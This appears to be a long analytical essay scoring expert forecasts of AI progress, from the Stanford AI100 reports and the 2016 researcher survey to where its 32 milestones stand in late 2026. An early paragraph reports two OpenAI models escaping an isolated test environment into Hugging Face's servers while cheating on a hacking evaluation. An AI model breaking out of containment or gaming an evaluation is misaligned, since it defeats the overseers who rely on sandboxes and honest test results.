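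His most useful forecast was that AI would probably keep overtaking the best people at games and online tasks sooner than at physical ones. He also expected people to remain better than robots at football for another 15 years. So far he has been right about the order. A Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and The Decoder reports that scores on a well-known test of fixing real software bugs rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. The best models also beat human experts on doctoral-level science questions. Yet a top model could read an analogue clock only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

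Stone's "do not come close" remark about replicating human intelligence has held up less well. AI still has not fully replicated human intelligence, since no system does everything that people do, but the remark gives a poor idea of what followed within two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had also generally expected slower progress than occurred.

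The statement about control is harder to judge because it joins a loss of control with a threat to humanity's existence. In July 2026, according to Infobae, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to do this. They were trying to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking ability. The incident does not refute what Stone wrote, because it was nowhere near a threat to humanity's existence, but it does show that a loss of control can happen without such a threat.

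### What the later Stanford panels made of it

The second AI100 panel reported in 2021. Its chair, Michael Littman of Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald in *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) that critics thought the first report included too narrow a range of perspectives. His panel answered a set of questions that later panels could answer again every five years, instead of projecting life in a future city as the first had, according to UT Austin's *AI becomes ubiquitous there are risks says new AI100 report*. Repeating the questions makes it easier to see how expert opinion has changed, though answers to broad questions may be no easier to score than projections.

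Littman told Brown University (2021) that AI had moved quickly since 2016, from something that mostly happened in laboratories to something "out in society affecting people's lives". He said it was doing things that people could only have dreamed about five or ten years earlier. His account partly conflicts with that of the first panel, which had written that AI already pervaded daily life.

The third panel, 12 people led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University, published its report on 10 November 2026. According to Smith, the panel concluded that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today, and that some risks once dismissed as science fiction are now emerging. Military AI, which the first panel had left out, had become "a transformative force in active conflicts".

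Wooldridge went further in a talk at Stanford a week later. Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI100* (2026), describes a closing part on the 2021 panel's predictions and on why insiders in the field underestimated how far scaling would go. Scaling means training the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with more and more data and computing power. The insiders did not lack information about the technology. Toby Walsh, a member of the 2021 panel, also sat on the 2026 panel.

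Stone's review and the 2026 report are mostly about different things, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about whether experts expected too much or too little. An expert could have underestimated the technology and still expected it to change a city too soon. Stone was most disappointed by progress in driverless transport, robots and help for poor communities. The 2026 panel was most surprised by what software could do, but much less impressed by the economic results so far. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the panel's judgement that AI "is not yet paying its way", because the effects do not show up in national economic data or company returns.

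The third panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the current pace continued.

### Dates from meetings and interviews

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. The institute later reported that the median date for human-level AI in a poll there was 2045, and that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Its summary does not include the number of voters.

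The institute's next large meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, is known mainly for a list of 23 principles for AI research, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One principle begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. This was reasonable advice for policymakers, but it contains no forecast that can be checked against later events.

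In June 2017 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked specialists when computers would be as capable as the human brain and published their answers separately, under the headline "Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away". The inventor Ray Kurzweil kept his long-standing prediction of 2029, while others expected it to take far longer.

The writer Martin Ford collected the most complete set of individual dates for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and asked each for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AGI. Eighteen answered, but only Kurzweil (2029) and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2200) let him publish their names with their dates.

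| Year for a 50% chance of AGI | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 2029 to 2040 | 4 |
| 2068 to 2098 | 7 |
| 2118 to 2200 | 7 |

News reports gave the average, 2099, and the median is about 2093. Neither figure describes the group well, because nobody chose a year between 2041 and 2067 and the answers span 171 years. These dates are much later than those from the earlier conference polls. Ford picked his interviewees for their prominence, whereas the AGI conferences attracted people who already thought AGI was worth working on, so the difference may come from who was asked.

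In a larger survey in early 2017, Toby Walsh asked 849 people when computers would be able to do human professions as well as people do. According to Timelines Wiki, AI experts gave a 90% chance of this by 2109, robotics experts by 2118, and a group made up mostly of non-experts, who had read an article about AI on a news site, by 2060. The last group also gave a 10% chance by 2026. No such machine exists yet, which was the likely outcome under that forecast.

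### Agreed texts and separate answers

The formats differ a good deal in how much anyone can score at the end of 2026:

| Forecast | People | Spread of views | What can be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, 2016 | 17, one agreed text | Not published | General direction only; the deadline is 2030 |
| Puerto Rico poll, 2015 | Number not given | Median 2045, some centuries later | Nothing yet |
| AAAI fellows, 2016 | 80 of 193 | From 10–25 years to never | That nobody expected it within ten years |
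| Ford's interviews, 2018 | 18 of 23 | 2029 to 2200 | Nothing until 2029 |

Kurzweil gave AGI only an even chance of arriving by 2029, so whether it does will be weak evidence of his accuracy. All the interviewees' forecasts together will be more informative. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, for example, 14 of Ford's 18 interviewees will have set their even-chance dates at least 28 years too late.

The Stanford report's predictions will be hard to assess even in 2030. Judges would have to decide how many driverless cars make them "commonplace" and how much use of AI counts as relying on it "heavily", and they could reasonably disagree. The standing committee hoped that later readers would learn from both the "failures and successes" of the predictions, and numerical thresholds would have made that much easier.

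The panel gave reasons as well as dates, and some of the reasons were good. It named expensive, unreliable hardware as the obstacle for home robots, and data rules and trust as the obstacles in medicine. Stone was still using these obstacles to explain slow progress almost a decade later. They were a fair guide to where AI would progress slowly, though not to where it would progress quickly.

Nobody knows whether discussion made the panel's 17 members more accurate. In his experiments at RAND, Dalkey could compare estimates from before and after discussion. The Stanford panel published no individual estimates, so readers can't tell whether the confident line on driverless transport was everyone's view or a compromise. A joint text can hide wide disagreement. Brooks sat on the panel, and two years later he gave the latest date of anyone in Ford's book. The panel could have kept its agreed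 text and added a footnote listing each member's private estimate of the chance that driverless vehicles would make a quarter of all car trips in a typical city by 2030.

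## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and its first scoring in 2023

The Stanford panel described city life in 2030 without giving any probabilities. In 2016 Grace and colleagues also collected thousands of dates and probabilities from machine-learning researchers, covering 32 milestones, four occupations and human-level AI. They noted that the researchers expected many of the milestones within ten years, so it would soon be possible to check how reliable such forecasts were. Two writers checked the forecasts in 2023, and both at first judged them good.

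### Who answered, and what they answered

Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take the survey. Of these 1,634 researchers, 352 replied. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes. Of the respondents, 82% worked in universities.

The organisers also looked up 399 people who had not replied. Respondents had spent less time in the field than this group (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, though both are statistically significant. The differences probably had little effect on the forecasts, because neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI.

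Most respondents began with a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the instructions were to assume that science would continue without major disruption, to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

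A smaller group instead began by forecasting when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and forecast when that would happen. Finally, they forecast full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

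The 32 milestones came later in the questionnaire. Each respondent saw four of them, picked at random, so between 24 and 52 people answered about each one. Roughly half of those people named years and the rest gave probabilities, so although 352 people took the survey, a typical median date comes from about twenty of them.

A milestone counted as feasible once a top lab could build the system in under a year. A task can therefore become feasible up to a year before anyone demonstrates it, or decades before if no one tries sooner.

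The first three columns of figures below give the median number of years after the survey, from the half of respondents who named years. The last column gives the median chance of success within ten years, from the other half. AI Impacts published both sets of figures.

| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 3 | 7 | 15 | 50% |
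| Do telephone banking as well as human staff | 3 | 6 | 10 | 40% |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2 | 7 | 15 | 25% |
| Compose a song good enough for the US top 40 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27.5% |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 3 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 90% |
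| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | 2 | 5 | 10 | 70% |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 55% |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km of city streets | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 15 | 35 | 55 | 5% |
| Prove new theorems fit for top journals | 10 | 50 | 90 | 5% |

The researchers expected AI to reach the game milestones first and the mathematics milestones last. They expected a robot to fold laundry about thirty years before a machine could match the best young mathematicians in a contest. After combining both halves, Grace and colleagues found that the researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. The combined dates for jobs were 2027 for truck driving, 2031 for retail sales and 2053 for surgery.

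The survey also asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with less of various inputs. The median answers were 50% less if hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, 50% less if algorithms had improved half as much, 40% less with half the funding, and 30% less with half the research effort. These researchers gave far more weight to funding and hardware than the AGI-09 respondents had, which was good judgement given how much of the later progress came from scaling up.

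### The same question with different answers

Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' probability curves and got an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, by 2061, and of full automation of labour within 122 years, by 2138. Full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, not 77 years later, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

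The gap also appears in the plain medians, so it does not come from the averaging. Respondents who named years gave medians of 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for full automation. Respondents who gave probabilities gave a median chance within twenty years of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

Nobody has established the cause. The respondents who forecast full automation had just answered several questions about particular jobs, including one they considered especially hard to automate, and that may have led them to give later dates. "Every task" is also abstract, so respondents may not have thought of the tasks that are hard to automate. The median date for replacing AI researchers was 50 years away, ten years later than the median for machines doing everything, including AI research.

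The jobs group's answers were also inconsistent with each other. Its median forecast was 100 years for the occupation expected to be among the last automated, but 90 years for full automation, which has to include that occupation. Unless different people skipped the two questions, some respondents contradicted themselves within a few lines.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017 that an effect this size made it hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion on the matter. He also pointed out that the averages concealed wide disagreement, with several respondents all but certain of human-level AI by 2035 and others giving it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Respondents with a first degree from an Asian university put a 50% chance of HLMI 30 years away, while those with one from North America put it 74 years away. The researchers seemed unaware of these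 differences. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, more than half of those who answered said "not much", according to AI Impacts.

The milestone forecasts also depended on whether people were asked for a year or a chance. For a top-forty song, those who named years gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, which meant 2026. The other half gave it a 27.5% chance by the same date. For a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, people who named years put a 10% chance ten years away, while the others gave it a 1% chance within ten years.

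The effect varied a lot between milestones, though. Fifteen of the 32 milestones had a median forecast of exactly ten years, so if wording made no difference, the other half of respondents should have given each of them a 50% chance within ten years. They gave seven of the fifteen a lower chance, five exactly 50%, and three a higher one, with an average of about 42%. The three with a higher chance were transcribing noisy speech, assembling any LEGO set, and producing a song that listeners would take for Taylor Swift's. For truck driving, both halves put the 50% chance at exactly ten years.

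The survey's best-known chart is easy to misread because it shows answers to three kinds of question on one timeline. Mathematics research appears several decades before AI research, but the mathematics item was a narrow task (proving theorems), while the AI item was a whole occupation, from a group whose dates were generally much later. AI Impacts warned readers not to conclude that the researchers thought their own work was harder than mathematics. Grace, the lead author, regards guesses like these as only weak evidence, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

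### Levermore's scoring

Levermore scored the milestones in February 2023, leaving out HLMI and the occupations. He also left out the respondents who had given probabilities for set dates, because the earliest of those dates was 2026. His result therefore covers only the half of the sample that named years, and the excluded half tended to expect later dates.

By February 2023, about six and a half years had passed since the survey. A task counted as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so Levermore treated anything demonstrated by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier. That put his cut-off five and a half years after the survey.

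For each milestone he used the highest probability whose forecast date had arrived by then. Poker got 90% and laundry got 50%, because the researchers' 90% date for poker and 50% date for laundry were both 5.5 years after the forecasts. Four milestones had not yet reached their 10% date (the theorems, the Putnam contest, the best-selling novel and deciphering a newly discovered language), and he rounded those up to 10%.

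Next he judged which milestones labs had publicly met, and counted ten:

- winning at poker
- grouping images of unfamiliar objects
- sorting very long lists
- writing simple Python code
- transcribing speech
- filming a scene from a new angle after seeing one short video of it
- explaining a machine's moves in a game
- answering three kinds of question: simple factual ones, open-ended ones, and ones with no definite answer

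The Brier score follows from those verdicts:

| Probability used | Milestones | Judged met | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives an average score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Nearly three-quarters of the 6.80 total comes from the six milestones in the first row that were reached despite a 10% forecast.

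To work out how many milestones the researchers had expected, Levermore used finer probabilities than he had for the score. He estimated by eye where each forecast stood at the cut-off, sorted the milestones into six groups, and added up:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% = 9.35

The researchers had expected about nine milestones to be met, and ten were. Drawing a straight line between the stated points for each milestone, instead of judging by eye, gives 9.2. The match is less impressive than it looks, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts like these would produce anywhere from about 5 to 13 successes if the milestones were independent, and a wider range if some depended on the same technology.

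The close total also combines two large errors in opposite directions. On the straight-line method, the researchers expected about four of the ten milestones that involved playing games or controlling robots to have happened, but only poker had. They expected about five of the other 22, and nine had happened. Levermore likewise wrote that text generation and coding had moved faster than the researchers thought, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

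He also tested whether the researchers would have scored better with different dates:

| Dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| All 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.21 |
| All 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| All 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

The summary at the top of Levermore's article gives 0.26 for the dates 1.5 times later. This looks like an error left over from the uncorrected first version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023). That version gave 0.26 and 0.27 for the two largest shifts, but its summary and its list had them in opposite orders.

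The larger shifts in dates may worsen the score less than he reported. Applying the rounding rule in his footnote to his published verdicts reproduces the 0.21, but gives 0.24 for dates 1.5 times later and 0.25 for dates 1.5 times sooner. The researchers' own dates still score best, but by a smaller margin.

Finally, he shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But that was a single shuffle, and it scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. A tougher comparison is a forecast of 30% for every milestone, which would have scored 0.215, almost exactly what the researchers scored. The researchers got the overall pace right, and their sense of which tasks were easier was better than a random order, but it didn't improve their score over treating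 all 32 tasks alike.

Rounding made little difference to the researchers' overall score, although Levermore worried that it was unfair to them because a forecast well above 10% but below 50% still counted as 10%. The straight-line method gives a score of 0.22, slightly worse than his. Rounding hurt the researchers on milestones that arrived but helped them on those that did not. For example, they gave the Angry Birds milestone a 50% chance of arriving within four years and a 90% chance within six. A straight line between those points puts it at 80% by the cut-off, but rounding counted it as 50%.

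### Alexander's grading

Four months later, Alexander graded the same milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), written for the magazine *Asterisk*. He used a simpler method, comparing the year each milestone happened, if it had, with the researchers' median date. Six had come earlier than the researchers expected and six later, so he found no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism. He called their accuracy "mind-boggling" and was especially struck that they had predicted the history essay for 2023.

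His table shows six milestones met early: the new-angle video, transcription, Python code, game explanations, open-ended questions, and questions without definite answers. The six late ones are harder to identify. Eleven milestones had a median date of 2023 or earlier. Of these, poker and the essay were met in the predicted year, while grouping images, sorting lists and answering simple factual questions were met up to a year after their dates. The other six had not been met by June 2023: telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, learning Atari games quickly, and translation, which still had half a year to go.

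Alexander reaches his total of six only by counting the three near misses as on time. A strict count would make nine late and six early, and would suggest that the researchers had been too optimistic about the near future. The definition of feasible gives him some support, since a system that appears in 2022 may have been within a lab's reach in 2021. Five of the eleven milestones met their dates with that allowance, and two without it. About half should arrive by their median dates, so five is close to the expected number.

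All six milestones that arrived early had a median forecast date of 2026. Nine others with the same date had not arrived by 2023, but they were not yet late, so they were counted as neither early nor late. A count taken halfway through the forecast period can therefore show similar numbers of early and late milestones by accident.

Alexander also checked the dates by which the researchers had been 90% sure a milestone would be reached, and found them wrong only once. They had given a machine a 90% chance of beating the best Angry Birds players by 2022, and none had. But only three milestones (poker, grouping images and Angry Birds) had passed their 90% dates by then, so the researchers missed one out of three. Three forecasts are too few to show either overconfidence or unusual accuracy.

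### Disputed verdicts

Alexander and Levermore agreed on 31 of the 32 milestones, differing only on the history essay, which Alexander counted as met and Levermore as unmet. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, because Alexander had commented on a draft of Levermore's scoring and the two had argued over individual verdicts in public.

Both had reasonable grounds. Levermore had looked for a public case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that earned a high mark, and had found none. One teacher had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. Another gave 5 out of 9 to a ChatGPT answer to the survey's example question, on how whaling affected the industrial revolution. That is a solid pass for a British pupil aged 14 to 16, but not a high grade. Alexander was writing in June, after the much stronger GPT-4 had come out. Levermore also came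 to think GPT-4 probably met the standard, but he kept to his February cut-off.

Alexander considered this the researchers' best forecast, correct to the year. But Levermore's system treated it as a 10% forecast, so counting the milestone as met would have made it one of their worst. The Brier score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.24, nearly as bad as assigning 50% to every milestone. With the straight-line method, the score would have changed by less than 0.01, so most of the worsening would have come from the rounding.

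The same arithmetic applies throughout the 10% group, where changing any one verdict moves the score by 0.025. Verdicts in the 50% group don't affect the score, because the gap is 0.5 either way. Levermore's first version had a score of 0.19. He then reversed two verdicts, deciding that machines had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain their own moves in games. StarCraft was in the 50% group, so the rise to 0.21 came entirely from the verdict on explaining moves.

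The Python milestone could easily have been scored as unmet. The survey required that the system "is given only" a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. By 2023 language models could write sorting programs without trouble, but their training data included many such programs. Levermore took the restriction to cover what a user gives the system when asking for the code. A colleague at AI Impacts thought it ruled out language models. On the stricter reading, the milestone was not met and the researchers' score improves to 0.19.

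If the true number of milestones met were 7, the bottom of Levermore's 90% range, and the three wrong verdicts were all in the 10% group, the score would be 0.14, an excellent result. If it were 15, the top of the range, with all five extra milestones in that group, the score would be 0.34, worse than giving every milestone a 50% chance. These are the extremes, but they give an idea of how much the score depends on judgments about wording.

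Levermore could also count only what labs had shown in public. After a few minutes' thought, he guessed there was a 40–50% chance that the top labs would have managed two of four neglected tasks if they had started a year earlier. The four were Angry Birds, laundry, learning Atari games quickly, and playing Go at the top level after only as many practice games as a human champion has played.

A secret success on three of those four tasks would not change his score, because they were in the 50% group. It would matter more to Alexander's tally, because Angry Birds was the only forecast he found outside the researchers' range, and the survey had told them to ignore whether any lab would choose to attempt a task.

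### Skill or luck

Alexander was impressed at first, but when the organisers repeated the survey in 2022, the new answers were much worse, and he began to suspect that the 2016 group had been lucky. He proposed that people who are unsure of a date give a number that sounds right. They can say "a few years" in any year to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless. If researchers always say that a moderately hard task is six or seven years away, the group that happens to be surveyed six or seven years before the breakthrough will look prescient.

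The 2016 answers support him. Of the 32 median dates, fifteen were exactly ten years away and another four exactly five. For six milestones, including transcribing noisy speech, writing a hit song and outrunning the world's fastest people through a city, the answers for the three probabilities were 5, 10 and 20 years. "Ten years" probably meant something like "not soon, but I expect to see it", because it is hard to believe that twenty or so people considered each of these milestones carefully and arrived at the same three figures.

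Some of this comes from taking medians, which land on round numbers when many people answer in round numbers. A rough answer can still be informative. The researchers gave poker three years and the theorems fifty, and they were right that poker would come long before the theorems. But their dates didn't help predict which of the fifteen milestones in the ten-year group would come first, and by 2023 only six of the fifteen had arrived.

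Alexander attributed the 2023 date for the essay milestone to a panel of 352 experts, but only 42 people answered that question, and only about half of them gave a year. The rest put the chance of reaching the milestone by 2026 at 25%. If the organisers had asked everyone for probabilities, the forecast would not have looked like a success.

Luck could as easily have hurt the researchers' score. According to Alexander, his judges found that ChatGPT alone had met five new milestones, so a large part of the record depends on when OpenAI released it. If it had come out in late 2023, both judges would have counted far fewer successes, and the total would have fallen well short of the nine that the researchers expected. Critics might then have cited the survey as an example of hype.

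Levermore thought his results should move sceptics only slightly towards the researchers' forecasts. He had found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades. Sarma and colleagues consider this the most important limitation of such surveys, since nobody can have a track record on human-level AI before it arrives. The milestones could still provide a much larger test than the one in 2023. Only 8 of the 32 median dates fell within the five and a half years Levermore examined, but 28 had passed by the end of 2026.

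## Where the 32 milestones stand at the end of 2026

On a reasonable reading of the survey's wording, AI had reached 16 of the 32 milestones by December 2026. Nine came early, two of them by decades, and seven came on time. Of the other 16, eight are overdue, six are too unclear to judge, and two are not yet due.

The median dates below come from the respondents who named years, counting from mid-2016. A milestone counts as on time if someone demonstrated it no later than a year after its median date, in line with the survey's definition of feasible. For milestones reached by mid-2023, the years mostly come from Alexander's grading. "Not shown" means no well-known public demonstration exists. An obscure one may exist, but it could not make a milestone that was already overdue in 2023 count as on time.

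### Language, code and images

| Milestone | Median date | Reached | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | late 2020 | 2021 | Both 2023 gradings accept it |
| Sort lists far longer than any in training | 2021 | 2022 | Both gradings accept it, though the method is open to dispute |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Do telephone banking as well as staff | 2022 | Disputed | Late in any case |
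| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | about 2024 | General-purpose language models |
| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 2024 | Undecided | No clean test |
| Film a scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 | 3D reconstruction from video |
| Write simple Python | 2026 | 2021 | OpenAI's Codex |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 2022 | OpenAI's Whisper |
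| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 2026 | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | Undecided | Good enough for most listeners, perhaps not for experts |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films alone | 2026 | Not shown | No known attempt |
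| Decipher a new language from one bilingual text | 2036 | Not shown | Not due |

AI reached eleven of these sixteen by their median dates. Several verdicts depend on which people AI has to match. The translation milestone required it to match someone fluent in both languages but not skilled at translating. Levermore marked the milestone as unmet in February 2023, partly because three bilingual friends thought they could translate web pages better than AI. By 2024, general-purpose language models were among the winners of the main annual machine translation contest. Few untrained bilinguals could match them across most kinds of text, and none could match them in every popular language.

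The standard for explaining game moves is also low. The survey's definition requires only an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", so the explanation doesn't have to give the real reason for the move. A language model can convincingly explain a chess program's move without access to the program's calculations.

An expert listener judges the reading-aloud milestone. Ordinary listeners can often no longer tell a cloned voice from a real one in a short clip. A sound engineer listening to a whole chapter might still notice the difference, and a fair test would need many such engineers.

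The telephone banking milestone had not been met by mid-2023, a year after its median forecast date, so it is late even if it has been met since. Many banks now use voice agents built on language models. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing one, then reversed the decision within weeks and apologised to the staff. The survey's wording included "many one-off tasks", and such systems tend to fail at these.

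The platypus test, as described in AI Impacts' printout of the questions, requires a system to pick out platypuses in nature photographs after seeing one labelled picture of a platypus. Today's image models can pick them out, but they were trained on thousands of platypus pictures. A proper test would need objects that appear nowhere on the internet.

Nobody seems to have tried the task with subtitled films, and there's little reason to, since a company that wants to translate a language will train its system on every recording, dictionary and web page it can find. The closest result to translating a newly discovered language came in 2024, when Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But those materials included a grammar book, which helps far more than a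 single bilingual text.

### Mathematics

The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Their median date for AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition was 2051, but it did so in December 2025. Their median date for AI to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals was 2066, but on a reasonable reading of that milestone, it did so in 2026.

The Putnam is a six-hour exam with twelve problems worth 120 points in total. According to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students took it on 6 December 2025. The top score was 110, the average was about 10 and the median was 2.

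The start-up Axiom received the same problems from an official proctor after each half of the exam had begun. Its program, AxiomProver, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the program solved all twelve problems, eight of them before time ran out. At ten points a problem, those eight would have earned 80 points, well below the best student's score, and all twelve would have earned 120. The survey didn't mention a time limit, so the result meets the milestone.

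Requiring exam conditions would have delayed this milestone by a few months at most. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 but failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got perfect scores at the next Olympiad, in July 2026.

AxiomProver often struggled with different things than the company's mathematicians did. Nearly everyone in the office failed to solve Problem A6, on divisibility by powers of two in a certain sequence, but the program solved it in five hours. A person can sketch a proof of Problem A5, on counting permutations, in a couple of paragraphs, but the program needed 518 minutes and 2,054 lines of Lean to cover every small case. In another problem, it needed more than 60 lines to prove a fact that was simple for a person. Axiom concluded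 that nobody yet has a good theory of what makes a problem hard for a machine.

General-purpose models could soon do this too. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a system that connected Anthropic's Claude model to tools for working in Lean and solved all twelve problems. Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 tools for Rocq, another proof-checking system, and it proved ten of the twelve on its own. The model's training data ended in May 2025, seven months before the exam, so it can't have memorised the answers.

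Memorisation is a bigger concern with older exams, whose solutions are online, but scores on them rose sharply in about a year. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes a leaderboard for 672 past Putnam problems written in Lean. A March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 3 of them with one try at each. By January 2026 the best system had solved 668, though it could make many attempts, at an average cost of $68 a problem.

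VentureBeat reported that Nomos 1, an open-source system, scored 87 on the 2025 exam working in ordinary written mathematics, which would have placed it second among the 3,988 people who took the 2024 exam. The 2024 exam had different problems and a top score of 90. The score looks less impressive against the 2025 winner's 110.

Results on unsolved problems followed within months. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* covers most of them:

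| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture |
| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations for flowing fluids |
| October 2026 | OpenAI publishes 706 significant results at once |
| 20 November 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announce a stronger Navier–Stokes result |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge, working with Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis |

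Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean rejects false steps, so the main worry is that the proof proves a slightly different statement or depends on a hidden assumption. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools compared the theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library and found a match. Several separate programs then checked the proof itself. Techno-Science's *An AI solves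 the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers found no extra unproved assumptions, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

The proof is correct and important, but the survey's milestone requires a machine that does such work "routinely and autonomously" and also comes up with the theorems.

The evidence for "routinely" is strong. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September. In October, an OpenAI model proved one of them, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had never expected to see that proof in his lifetime.

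It is harder to establish that Claude produced the proof "autonomously". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's account, in which he chose two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. He worked with Claude for about six weeks and doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. His role was closer to a supervisor's than a co-author's, but he chose the direction.

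Some evidence also suggests that machines can come up with theorems. Before the full proof, Anthropic staff had asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but according to Anthropic the attempt produced a new result as a by-product. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

*Hurtling through 2026* reports its author's January 2026 forecast that AI had only about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science venue by the end of the year. By August the author thought this forecast had been too cautious, at least in spirit. Critics replied that AI still could not explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided. That objection matters less for the 2016 survey, which required the theorems and proofs but not readable papers.

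No single case clearly meets every condition, so a strict judge could say the milestone hasn't been met. But the labs behind these results could very likely remove the remaining human guidance within a year, which would be enough for the task to count as feasible. Even if the strict judge is right, the researchers' median date is likely to be decades too late.

It is unclear whether the survey's physics milestone, due in 2026, has been met, for the same reason as with the platypus. The milestone requires a system that explores a virtual world and writes down the equations governing it, for example by experimenting with a ball and arriving at Newton's laws. A current model could very probably do that, but Newton's laws are already in its training data, so a fair test would need a world with unfamiliar physics.

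### Games

| Milestone | Median date | Reached | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | Pluribus |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | Not shown | Small academic teams have tried |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen | 2021 | Not shown | AlphaStar came close in 2019 |
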